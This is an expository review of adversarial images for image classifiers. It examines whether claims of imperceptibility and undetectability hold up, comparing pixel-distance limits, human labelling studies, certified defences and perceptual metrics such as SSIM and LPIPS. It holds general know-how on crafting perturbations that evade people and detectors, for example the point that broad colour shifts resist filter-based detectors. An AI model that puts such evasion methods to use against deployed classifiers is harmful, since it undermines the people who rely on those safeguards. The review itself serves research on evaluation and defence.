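# Measuring whether adversarial images escape human viewers and automated detectors

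## Adversarial images and the two kinds of inspection they may face

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture, stored as a grid of numbers, and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "horse", "stop sign" or "3". Nearly all classifiers in this field are neural networks, which are programs with internal numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network labels most of a large collection of example pictures correctly. An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered so that a classifier that labelled the original correctly gives the altered version a wrong label. An unaltered picture is called a clean image, and the pixel-by-pixel difference between the adversarial image and its original is called the perturbation. The usual term in the literature is "adversarial example", which also covers sound, text and computer files.

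Researchers who publish a method for making adversarial images often claim that people will not notice the alteration and that automated checks will not flag it. These claims concern two different kinds of inspection, so each needs its own evidence.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained how a change too faint to see can affect a classifier. Suppose a classifier scores an image by multiplying each of its $n$ pixel values by a weight and adding up the products. If every pixel value moves by a small amount $\epsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the score grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. A colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so the score can change a lot even though no single value moves by more than $\epsilon$. Random noise of the same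 size mostly cancels out in the sum. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had already found this difference between random noise and targeted changes. A classifier got 51% of handwritten digits right under random noise so heavy that they were hardly readable, but got none right after a far smaller change aimed at that classifier.

### What the standard definition leaves to a formula

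Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, wrote out the definition that most papers use. Call the original $x$, the altered image $\hat{x}$, the classifier $F$ and the correct label $c$. Then $\hat{x}$ is adversarial if

$$F(x) = c, \qquad F(\hat{x}) \neq c, \qquad D(x, \hat{x}) \leq \varepsilon.$$

In words, the classifier labels the original image correctly and the altered image incorrectly, and the distance $D$ between the two images is at most a threshold $\varepsilon$. The first condition excludes images that the classifier already gets wrong. Without the limit on distance, one could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog and count the new label as a success.

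Anyone can check the labels by running the classifier. The distance is harder to check, because it is meant to show that the altered picture still looks the same to a person, and nobody has a formula for that. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, conceded that a rigorous definition of visual similarity would have to capture human perception formally, and observed that earlier work had mostly used a pixel distance instead. A pixel distance (or Lp norm) measures the size of the perturbation from pixel values alone, for example by counting the values that changed or taking the largest single change. Checking that $D \leq \varepsilon$ is therefore a substitute for asking viewers whether the two pictures look the same, and finding that every image satisfies it doesn't show that viewers would agree.

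Unrestricted attacks drop the limit and can change colour, texture or content by any amount. The resulting images are still adversarial because the classifier labelled the original correctly and mislabels the altered version.

### Three claims about people

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) sorts attacks by what the attacker may do to the input. Three of its categories correspond to separate claims about what a person might fail to notice, and papers tend to blur these claims together.

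An alteration is *content-preserving* if people still name the same object in the picture. It is *imperceptible* if a viewer cannot tell the adversarial image from its original when shown both. Gilmer and colleagues prefer the word "indistinguishable" because it makes the comparison with the original explicit, and they note that the outcome depends on how long the viewer has and how hard they try. An image is *natural-looking* if a viewer shown only the adversarial image rates it as real as a clean one. These three properties are tested by a naming task, a side-by-side comparison and a rating of single images, respectively, and applying a result from one test to another property requires an argument.

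Imperceptibility is the most demanding of these. A viewer who cannot tell the copy from the original will name the same object in both and find both equally realistic. The reverse does not hold. A face with green skin is still recognisable as a face but does not look natural, and a natural-looking photograph may show a different animal from the original.

Which claim matters depends on who is looking and why. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and alters the video to get past a copyright filter. The audience knows the stream is pirated and will tolerate cropping or an added border as long as it can follow the fight. Someone who disguises his face to get past both a recognition camera and a security guard has to look like an ordinary visitor, but the guard has no original to compare him with. Gilmer and colleagues also searched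 for a real system in which the attacker would strictly need an indistinguishable change, but in 2018 they could not find a compelling example.

Published definitions of adversarial images make different claims about how people see them, and some make several at once. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) requires only that a human would still put the image in the same class. *When Not to Classify* (2017), which proposes a way to detect attacks, requires that people cannot perceive the change and that the classifier's label disagrees with the human consensus. The introduction to *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) first describes an adversarial example as a "naturally-looking" input and, a few sentences later, as a picture that can seem identical to the original.

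### Faint noise, a slight rotation, a recoloured wall

In their main demonstration of faint noise, Goodfellow and colleagues changed each pixel value by 0.007, which they equate with the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, and called the change "imperceptibly small". If that is right, people would see the same object, no difference from the original, and nothing odd about the altered image on its own. The same paper also reports attacks on handwritten digits with a change of 0.25, a quarter of the way from black to white, at which a simple classifier got 99.9% of the digits wrong. The paper defends this larger change on the grounds that people can still read the digits easily, which is a claim about content, not visibility. Grey speckle that strong is plainly visible on a black-and-white digit, so the two demonstrations support claims of very different strength, even though their methods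 are similar.

People will name the same object when a photograph is tilted by a few degrees, and crooked photographs are common enough that the picture need not look suspicious. Someone who sees both versions can spot the tilt, so the image is not strictly imperceptible, even if Sharif and colleagues describe slightly rotated objects as indistinguishable. The pixel distance is also very large. In two small images altered by rotation and shifting, Sharif and colleagues counted at least 3,010 changed values out of 3,072, and a distance limit of the usual size would reject both. Engstrom and colleagues found that the worst combination of rotation and shift cut a classifier's accuracy from 76% to 31% on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Their search allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image, and they filled the empty corners with black.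 A 30-degree tilt with black corners is not slight, and a viewer might well find it strange without seeing the original.

The recoloured wall comes from *ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019), an unrestricted attack that divides a photograph into regions. It leaves the colours of people unchanged and keeps sky, water and vegetation within ranges that people regard as natural. Everything else, including walls and curtains, may take any colour. Lightness stays fixed, which preserves shapes. A viewer who sees only a room with a blue wall has no reason to doubt it, but would spot the difference at once if also shown the original with a cream wall. Shamsabadi and colleagues nevertheless require the perturbation to be "unnoticeable", which they define as objects keeping their shape and arrangement and colours looking natural. Most readers will take the word to mean imperceptible,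 but this definition describes content preservation plus naturalness. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of attacks, drifts further from it by describing ColorFool's changes as "remaining undetected by humans".

### The detector and the classifier under attack

Adversarial images may also face inspection by a detector, a program that tries to separate them from clean images. The target classifier has a different task, which is to label what is in the picture. The attack success rate, the share of attempted images that the target classifier mislabels, therefore doesn't show how many a detector would catch. A detector could flag every image even if the attack succeeded on all of them.

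A photograph of a horse can be altered so that a classifier mislabels it, yet still be detected as altered, so a researcher has to measure mislabeling and detection separately. This distinction is easy to miss in security writing, where the target classifier is often itself a detector of something else. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked classifiers that sort PDF files into malicious and legitimate. A malicious file that was labeled legitimate had therefore also evaded detection.

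Shamsabadi and colleagues first ran their adversarial images through simple filters (coarser colour steps, smoothing, JPEG compression) and counted how often the classifier still gave a wrong label. Used this way, a filter may correct the label, but it doesn't warn anyone that the image is adversarial. Separately, they used the filters to build a detector and reported "undetectability", the share of adversarial images that it failed to identify. (The section on detector errors discusses how to weigh such misses against false alarms on clean images.) They also argue that small, distance-limited perturbations often consist of fine-grained noise, which filter-based defences can pick up, while broad shifts of colour are more robust to these defences. If so, the images that are hardest for a person to tell from their originals may be easier for a program to catch, while an image like the blue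 wall may be easier for the person to notice and harder for the program to catch.

A detector can also be part of the system it protects. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the field, describes a robot's vision system that was trained to recognise 28 household objects and rejects any image too far from the training examples. This rule worked only against small perturbations, and it caused some errors on clean images. Larger perturbations made the network's internal representation of the image indistinguishable from that of the wrong object, although the image itself still looked nothing like that object.

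### What the attacker knows

Researchers who report an attack state how much access the attacker has to the model. White-box access lets the attacker see the model's internals, including its weights, while black-box access only lets the attacker submit images and read the outputs, sometimes with a limit on the number of queries. Biggio and Roli add an intermediate gray-box case, where the attacker knows the type of classifier and trains a substitute on similar data. They also caution that even a black-box attacker knows roughly what task an image classifier performs and that its inputs are pixels.

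A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so a defence should look weaker under white-box attack. When a paper reports the reverse, Gilmer and colleagues treat it as a sign that the evaluation was incomplete. But access alone does not make an attack strong. Engstrom and colleagues found that trying a grid of rotations and shifts, which needs only queries, was much more effective than a method that used the model's internals.

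If there is a detector, a paper has to state the attacker's access to it separately from access to the classifier, because an attacker may know every weight of the classifier without knowing that a detector exists. This access matters because an attack method that ignores the defender's models produces a recognisable family of images, which a detector can learn to spot. There is no fixed family to learn once the attack depends on those models. Gilmer and colleagues connect this to an episode in which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke many published detectors.

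### Where the assumption of invisibility came from

Attacks on classifiers predate concern about whether changes to the input are visible. Biggio and Roli trace them to work on spam filters in 2004, in which a few well-chosen changes to an email got it past the filter while keeping the message readable. The aim was content preservation, since a spammer has no reason to hide the changes.

The assumption that adversarial changes are invisible came from Szegedy and colleagues in 2013. According to Biggio and Roli, they were trying to understand what neural networks had learned, and searched for the smallest change to an image that would switch its label. They expected the object or its background to change, and were surprised to see almost no difference. Their wording varies between sections. They call the perturbation "hardly perceptible" in the abstract and "imperceptible" in the introduction,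 and in the discussion they call the images "indistinguishable" from regular ones. As evidence, they offer sample pictures and an average distortion of about 0.0065 across 64 images, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, but they report no test with viewers.

Biggio and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the same year and often shares the credit, did not assume that the changes would be invisible. They limited the distance between the original and the altered input to represent the attacker's effort or cost, such as the number of words a spammer can change before the message loses its meaning. Their one image experiment alters a handwritten 3 so that the classifier labels it 7. The change is visible, and in one version the digit becomes a blend of the two numerals. Yet Sharif and colleagues cite this paper for the condition $D \leq \varepsilon$ and explain it as a requirement that the two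 inputs look similar, not as a limit on the attacker. Biggio and Roli later wrote that the main misconception about such attacks is the idea that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed.

Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty defence papers that worked within a distance limit, but in the same year Sharif and colleagues found that little earlier work had examined human perception explicitly. Their own experiments asked people to label images and used agreement on the label as a proxy, though they acknowledged that giving two images the same label is different from being unable to tell them apart. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) notes that authors often claim their perturbations are imperceptible, but that none of the image attacks it reviews takes human perception into account directly. It also shows that when the target network is robust, or the attacker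 wants a very confident wrong answer, the perturbation has to grow, and people can then see patterns, especially in smooth, even parts of the picture.

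## Pixel distance and why equal distances can look different

The formulas that stand in for a human viewer in attack papers all start from the same list of numbers. Take an original image $x$ and an adversarial image $\hat{x}$, each with $d$ pixel values that run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), and write $\delta_i = \hat{x}_i - x_i$ for the change in value number $i$. The three most common pixel distances are

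$$\|\delta\|_0 = \text{number of } i \text{ with } \delta_i \neq 0, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d} \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

L0 counts the changed values, L2 is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and L∞ is the largest single change. The general formula $(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$ gives L2 when $p = 2$ and L∞ in the limit as $p$ grows, because the largest change dominates the sum. The formula is undefined at $p = 0$, so L0 shares the notation but is defined separately. Some papers count whole pixels for L0 instead of values. A colour pixel holds three values, so the two counts can differ by up to a factor of three.

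Engineers who work on image compression and restoration usually report mean squared error (MSE) or peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR):

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \delta_i^2 = \frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{d}, \qquad \mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{M^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}.$$

Here $M$ is the largest possible pixel value, which is 1 on this scale and 255 in an 8-bit file. PSNR is measured in decibels (dB). A higher PSNR means a closer match, and halving every change adds about 6 dB. Wang and Bovik (2009) point out in *Mean Squared Error* that PSNR gives no information beyond MSE unless the images have different brightness ranges. Both can also be calculated from L2 once the image size is known, so reporting L2, MSE and PSNR together gives no more information than reporting L2 alone.

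### Why researchers use these formulas

Researchers use pixel distances partly because they take little computation. Wang and Bovik count one multiplication and two additions per pixel value for MSE, which has no settings to choose. MSE is also differentiable, so a program can calculate how a tiny change to any pixel will alter the error and adjust the image to reduce it. L0 lacks this property because it jumps by one whenever a value changes. A program can enforce an L∞ limit by trimming any value that has moved too far. Habit is another reason, and Wang and Bovik describe one prevailing attitude to MSE as "everyone else uses it".

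A certified defence is a classifier with a proof that no perturbation up to a certain size can change its label for a given image. It needs such a formula because the proof has to cover an exactly defined set of images, and "every image that looks the same to a person" does not define one. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) lists three main routes to a certificate: formal verification of the network, networks with a limit on how fast their output can change as the input changes, and randomised smoothing.

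Smoothing shows how closely the proof depends on the distance. The defence adds random noise of strength $\sigma$ to many copies of the image and returns the label that wins most often. If the winning label has probability $p_A$, above one half, then no perturbation with an L2 size below

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can change the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.9$, $R$ is about 0.64. As *RRISE* (2026) explains, researchers estimate $p_A$ from as many as 100,000 noisy copies per photograph and put a cautious lower bound into the formula.

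*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) notes that researchers also convert L2 guarantees into L∞ guarantees. This conversion greatly shrinks the guaranteed radius. If none of an image's $d$ values changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the L2 distance can reach $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, and for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388. An L2 radius of 0.64 therefore covers L∞ changes of only about 0.0016, less than half the smallest step that an 8-bit file can record.

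### Faint noise and a white square

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose someone alters two copies of it. In one copy, every value moves by 8/255, up or down at random. In the other, a black square of 7 by 7 pixels turns white and nothing else changes.

| Measure | Every value moves by 8/255 | One 7×7 square turns white |
|---|---|---|
| L0 (changed values) | 150,528 | 147 |
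| L2 | 12.17 | 12.12 |
| L∞ | 0.031 | 1 |
| MSE | 0.00098 | 0.00098 |
| PSNR | 30.07 dB | 30.10 dB |

The noisy copy has a faint grain all over, and the other has a plain white square about 3% as wide as the picture. L2, MSE and PSNR hardly distinguish them because all three use squared changes, so one change from black to white counts as much as 1,016 changes of 8/255. The 147 values in the square therefore count about as much as the noisy copy's 150,528 small changes.

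L∞ and L0 do separate the two copies. The noisy copy meets an L∞ limit of 8/255, and the copy with the square exceeds it. The reverse is true for an L0 limit of 1% of the values. Reporting all the measures together would therefore distinguish these two copies, but it doesn't distinguish every pair of images that look different. Raising every value by 8/255 makes the picture slightly brighter without adding grain, yet all five figures match those of the noisy copy. Wang and Bovik show this with a larger change. They add the same constant to every pixel in one copy and randomly add or subtract it at each pixel in the other, and the two results look drastically different.

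Pixel distances do not depend on the sign of a change, its position, or the image content beneath it. Shuffling the pixels of the original and altered images in the same way leaves every distance unchanged, although it can make noise much easier to see. In Wang and Bovik's example, noise of even strength looks severe on the smooth skin of a face but is negligible in patterned areas. Pixel distances also give every pixel the same weight, so, as *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) observes, MSE does not reflect that a small error on a traffic light may matter more than a larger one in a flat background.

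Wang and Bovik's best-known illustration is a portrait of Einstein altered in many ways. Contrast stretching, brightening, two kinds of noise, heavy JPEG compression and blurring all give an MSE between 306 and 313 on the 0-to-255 scale, but the resulting images range from nearly perfect to badly damaged. Two changes of equal size can also differ in whether they alter what the image shows. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple at an L2 distance of 19. Random noise of the same L2 size, which they describe as imperceptible, left the bird in place.

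Some evaluations still use distance as a direct measure of visibility. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (Guo, Bao and colleagues, 2021) divides the size of each perturbation by the size of the original image, averages the results, and states that a smaller figure means a more imperceptible adversarial image. With L2 as the distance, the faint grain and the white square would get almost the same score.

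### A small distance is not necessary for similarity

Sharif and colleagues split the case against pixel distance into two parts, based on whether the condition $C$, defined as $D(x, \hat{x}) \leq \varepsilon$, is necessary for similarity and whether it is sufficient. If $C$ is *necessary*, every image that looks similar to the original lies within the limit. If $C$ is *sufficient*, every image within the limit looks similar to the original.

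Small rotations and shifts are evidence that two images can look alike without being close in pixel distance. In the two rotated and shifted pictures that Sharif and colleagues measured, the L2 distance was at least 15.83 out of a possible 55.43, and the L∞ distance was at least 0.87 out of 1. These distances are large because the formula compares values at the same position in the grid. When an edge between black and white moves by one pixel, the values along it change by the full range, although the object looks the same. Small shifts and rotations of the Einstein portrait also give an MSE between 577 and 873, two to three times that of the blurred copy, with negligible loss of visible quality.

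These rotated images are stronger evidence against pixel distance as a test of content or naturalness than as a test of strict imperceptibility, because a tilt is easy to spot next to the original. They also reveal a practical gap in defenses, because a classifier trained only on perturbations within a pixel-distance limit may not withstand a rotated image outside that limit.

### A small distance is not sufficient either

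Sharif and colleagues tested sufficiency in three online studies with 399 participants, one study for each distance. Separate groups labelled 25 pictures each, choosing from ten labels. The researchers used this task rather than asking how similar two pictures looked because pictures can be similar in many ways. The original and altered versions are certainly not similar if two groups name different things in them, and probably similar if the groups name the same thing.

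One group saw clean images, and another saw ordinary adversarial images, built to fool only the classifier. A third group saw images that were about as far from the originals but were built to mislead people as well. The L0 study used MNIST, which contains handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. The other two studies used CIFAR-10, which contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes.

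| Study | Size of the change | Clean | Ordinary adversarial | Made to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, digits | 4.9% of pixels (ordinary), 4.5% (misleading) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, photographs | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, photographs | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

*Share of pictures that participants labelled correctly, on average.*

The digits give the clearest result. A team member edited 75 of them by hand, changing about 35 pixels in each, and the participants' majority vote was wrong on all of them. Participants rated their certainty in these wrong answers at 4.19 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.47 for clean digits. Confidence fell to about 3 for the photographs, which suggests that they looked unclear rather than like convincing pictures of something else. The misleading images lowered accuracy significantly in all three studies, so a distance limit of this size does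 not guarantee that people will see the same object.

### What the misleading images show about typical attacks

One counterexample disproves sufficiency but doesn't show how often an attack produces such an image. Sharif and colleagues built theirs on purpose, and they warn readers not to conclude that published adversarial images are visible. An attack program searches for an image that fools the classifier, and most of the images it finds within the limit may look harmless to people, even if the limit also allows images that do not.

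The images were small and the limits were generous. The L∞ limit of 0.1 is more than three times 8/255. The L2 limit of 6 on a 32-by-32 photograph corresponds to a typical change of about 28/255 per value, or a PSNR of 19 dB. Sharif and colleagues chose this L2 limit by trial because they found no published threshold for imperceptible changes. They accept that lower limits might make the condition sufficient, but add that attacks may then find no successful images.

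The middle column of the table is the most relevant to typical attacks. For the digits and the L2 photographs, people's accuracy did not fall significantly below that on clean images. In the L∞ study it fell by 12 percentage points, even though Sharif and colleagues had steered these "ordinary" images towards a high score on SSIM, a perceptual metric. They had done something similar in the L2 study, so an attack without this steering might have lowered accuracy further in both. Even 97% correct labels would show only that people could still recognise the content, and they might still have noticed the change.

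In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) later tested a common current limit, an L∞ distance of 8/255. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to resist attack and then ran AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, against it. The classifier got 2,629 of 10,000 images wrong, though nobody had designed the images to mislead people. Three people labelled those 2,629 images with about 64% accuracy, which was 25% lower than on the clean versions. With GPT-4 as a fourth rater, the team judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning that they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the human raters chose the same wrong label as the classifier.

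The evidence is weak because all three people belonged to the research team. The 2,629 images also probably include several hundred that the classifier gets wrong even when unaltered, since its accuracy on clean images was 93.68%. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that 8/255 is safely below the level at which content changes, at least on pictures this small.

How much a perturbation of a given size affects people seems to depend heavily on the classifier it targets. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) used photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, a size at which two unrelated pictures are typically about 130 apart in L2. People saw each altered photograph for a fifth of a second and chose which of nine kinds of animal it showed. At an L2 distance of 30, perturbations aimed at an ordinary classifier barely affected their answers,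 while those aimed at a classifier trained to resist attack changed about 90% of them. Varying the viewing time between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference. When the researchers steered an image towards a particular wrong animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time.

A typical attack on an undefended classifier usually leaves the object recognisable, but the distance limit alone does not explain why. Resistant classifiers rely more on features that people also use, so an attack on one may have to change the object people see. Sharif and colleagues attacked two of the most resistant networks then known, which may explain part of the fall from 91% to 79%.

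A classifier can be provably robust to small pixel changes and still be wrong, because the proof only guarantees that it keeps the original label, even if the change makes the image look like something else. Tramèr and colleagues made small changes to handwritten digits that led people to read a different digit, while staying within the limits that defences use. One certified classifier was proven to be at least 87% accurate under any L∞ change up to 0.4. On 100 automatically altered digits, it kept the original label 96% of the time, as expected from the proof, but matched the digit people saw only 63% of the time. On 50 digits altered by hand, that second figure was 12%.

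A better formula could reduce such errors, but Tramèr and colleagues show why a perfect one is hard to find. A perfect distance would always place pictures with the same human label closer together than pictures with different labels. Anyone could then classify a new picture by finding the nearest labelled example, and would always agree with people. Finding such a distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification task.

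### Distance limits in recent papers

Papers from 2026 still use these distances, and 8/255 is still a common limit for L∞. *SORA* (2026), on training classifiers to resist attack, uses it for most of its datasets, describing this as "similar to all previous works". For greyscale images of tissue, it lowers the limit to 3/255 to keep the change imperceptible and avoid altering the true label. *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (2026), on tracing generated images to their source, tests attacks at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255 and also reports PSNR and two perceptual metrics. Such limits persist partly because they make results comparable. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up a public leaderboard that ranks classifiers under L∞ and L2 limits, and a new defence has to be tested under the same conditions to be listed.

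Stress tests use larger limits. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tests limits from 2/255 to 32/255 for L∞ and from 0.125 to 2 for L2, and labels 8/255 and 0.5 "medium". *MAPE* (2026), which proposes a defence, goes up to 24/255, close to the limit in Sharif and colleagues' L∞ study. The assumption that an image keeps its content is doubtful at these sizes. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which a patterned change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain, and other work in which changes of 32/255 turned one CIFAR-10 class into another.

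Distance limits do not transfer between measures or image sizes. Changing every value of a 32-by-32 colour photograph by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 1.74, more than three times the "medium" L2 limit, and the same change on a 224-by-224 photograph gives 12.2. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) uses L1, the sum of all the absolute changes, with main limits of 2 and 4 on CIFAR images and 10 and 20 on ImageNet. Turning a single colour pixel from black to white gives an L1 distance of 3.

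*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) argues against reporting accuracy at one fixed limit and proposes a curve that shows how accuracy falls as the allowed perturbation grows. This makes the result less dependent on an arbitrary threshold, but the curve still measures perturbation by pixel distance, so it cannot show where people begin to notice the changes. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), which attacks models that answer questions about pictures, is more careful than most papers about what its limit means. It reports its main results at a limit of 8/255, notes that a minority of the changes are perceptible on close inspection, and makes "no claim of invisibility".

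## Perceptual metrics and how well they predict human judgement

A full-reference metric compares an altered image with its original, so it is most relevant to the claim that a change is imperceptible. Metrics that score an image alone, or compare collections of images, are covered later, under naturalness. Engineers designed most perceptual metrics to grade blur, compression and transmission errors. Adversarial perturbations can have different properties, so a metric that predicts how viewers judge blurred photographs may not predict how they judge adversarial ones.

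### SSIM and CIEDE2000

Zhou Wang, Alan Bovik and two colleagues published the structural similarity index (SSIM) in 2004. It compares small patches rather than single pixels. For a patch $x$ of the original and the patch $y$ at the same place in the altered image, a program calculates the mean brightness of each ($\mu_x$, $\mu_y$), the standard deviation of each ($\sigma_x$, $\sigma_y$), which measures contrast, and the covariance $\sigma_{xy}$, which is high when both patches get lighter and darker in the same places. These give three ratios, for luminance, contrast and structure:

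$$l = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1}{\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1}, \qquad c = \frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_y + C_2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2}, \qquad s = \frac{\sigma_{xy} + C_3}{\sigma_x\sigma_y + C_3}.$$

Each ratio equals 1 when the patches match in that respect. The small constants keep the ratios stable where a patch is very dark or flat. The SSIM of two patches is the product of the three ratios. With the usual choice of $C_3 = C_2/2$, the contrast and structure ratios merge into a single fraction:

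$$\mathrm{SSIM} = l \cdot c \cdot s = l \cdot \frac{\sigma_{xy} + C_3}{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2) + C_3}.$$

The score for the whole image is the average over all patches.

Unlike pixel distances, SSIM distinguishes between raising every pixel value by 8/255 and randomly raising or lowering each value by 8/255. With the standard constants ($C_1 = 0.0001$ and $C_2 = 0.0009$ for values from 0 to 1), a flat, mid-grey patch scores 0.998 after the uniform increase but about 0.48 after the random changes, because the noise adds a pattern where there was none. On a strongly textured patch with a standard deviation of 0.2, the same noise gives a score of about 0.99. This fits Wang and Bovik's example of noise on smooth and patterned areas.

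SSIM compares patches at the same position, so a small shift lowers the score even if the picture looks the same. Researchers also often calculate SSIM on greyscale copies, so ColorFool, which recolours walls but keeps their lightness, can turn a cream wall blue with little effect on the score.

CIEDE2000 is a formula for the difference between two colours, published by the International Commission on Illumination in 2001. A program first converts each colour to CIELAB, a coordinate system with one axis for lightness and two for colour. It then calculates the differences in lightness ($\Delta L'$), in chroma or vividness ($\Delta C'$), and in hue ($\Delta H'$), and combines them:

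$$\Delta E_{00} = \sqrt{\left(\frac{\Delta L'}{k_L S_L}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\Delta C'}{k_C S_C}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\Delta H'}{k_H S_H}\right)^2 + R_T \frac{\Delta C'}{k_C S_C}\frac{\Delta H'}{k_H S_H}}.$$

The $S$ terms reduce the weight of differences that people see less easily. For chroma, $S_C = 1 + 0.045\,\bar{C}'$, where $\bar{C}'$ is the average chroma of the two colours. A one-unit difference in chroma therefore counts as almost 1 near grey but about 0.31 for a vivid colour with a chroma of 50. The $k$ terms adjust for viewing conditions and normally equal 1, and $R_T$ corrects an error among blues. As a rule of thumb, people can just see a total difference of about 1 between two large, even patches side by side.

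Because a photograph is not a large, even patch of colour, researchers apply the CIEDE2000 formula to each pixel and then average or add up the results. This discards the position of each change, so CIEDE2000 improves on pixel distance for recolouring but still doesn't account for layout. An average can also stay low when a small area changes colour completely.

### LPIPS and the forced-choice task behind it

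LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) replaces hand-written formulas with the internals of an image classifier. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, introduced it. The program feeds both images through a trained network and records the outputs of several layers. Each layer produces a grid with a list of numbers, called channels, at every position. The program scales each list to length 1, multiplies every channel by a weight, and takes the squared difference between the two images. It averages these over positions and adds up the layers:

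$$d(x, \hat{x}) = \sum_j \frac{1}{W_j H_j} \sum_{h,w} \left\| w_j \odot \left(\phi^j_{hw}(x) - \phi^j_{hw}(\hat{x})\right) \right\|_2^2.$$

Here $\phi^j_{hw}$ is the scaled list at position $(h, w)$ of layer $j$, the grid is $W_j$ by $H_j$, and $w_j$ holds the channel weights. A distance of 0 means the two images produce the same features.

The LPIPS channel weights come from people's answers in a two-alternative forced-choice task. Zhang and colleagues showed participants a reference patch and two distorted versions of it, and had them choose the version more similar to the reference. *TRIG* (2026), on the realism of generated textures, traces the method to Gustav Fechner's work in the 1860s and explains that it avoids rating scales, which people use differently and where their ratings shift as they go along. During training, a small extra network predicts the share of votes from the two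 LPIPS distances, and the program adjusts the channel weights to bring that prediction closer to the real share.

The same task can grade any metric. If four of five people chose the first version, a metric that gives that version the smaller distance gets 80% credit, and one that gives the other version the smaller distance gets 20%. Even a person would not score 100%, because people disagree with each other. When a share $p$ choose one option, a randomly chosen participant would score $p^2 + (1-p)^2$ on average, or 68% for a four-to-one split. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) describes this as the probability that two random participants agree.

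*Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) lists scores on the validation part of this dataset, known as BAPPS. L2 scores 63.2%, SSIM 63.1%, DISTS 68.9% and LPIPS 69.8%, where guessing would score 50%. Much of the shortfall from 100% comes from disagreement between people. On the 12,227 cases where all five people agreed, L2 and SSIM match their choice about 80% of the time and LPIPS 92%.

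These scores have two limits as evidence about adversarial images. First, BAPPS contains no adversarial images. Its distortions are ordinary damage, artefacts from neural networks, and the output of programs that sharpen, enlarge or colour pictures. Second, viewers judged which of two pictures looked closer to a reference, which doesn't show whether they could see a difference between the closer picture and the reference. Zhang and colleagues ran a separate same-or-different test for that.

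LPIPS depends on the network that supplies its features, and a better classifier does not necessarily make a better metric. Zhang and colleagues got their best results with AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. *Linear Prediction* cites later work in which more accurate classifiers produced features that matched human judgements less closely.

### DISTS and tolerance for texture

LPIPS compares features position by position, so replacing one patch of grass with another can produce a large distance even if both look like the same lawn. DISTS (Deep Image Structure and Texture Similarity), which Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020) presented in *Image Quality Assessment*, allows for such swaps. It takes feature maps from a modified version of VGG, another classifier, and compares each pair of maps as a whole with two ratios like those in SSIM:

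$$\mathrm{DISTS}(x, \hat{x}) = 1 - \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \left( \alpha_{ij}\, l(x^{(i)}_j, \hat{x}^{(i)}_j) + \beta_{ij}\, s(x^{(i)}_j, \hat{x}^{(i)}_j) \right).$$

Here $x^{(i)}_j$ is feature map $j$ in layer $i$. The ratio $l$ compares the average of each map, which describes texture, and $s$ compares the pattern of highs and lows across the map, which describes structure. Training sets the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to match human ratings of quality and to give low distances between samples of the same texture. The pixels serve as layer 0, so two different images never produce identical features.

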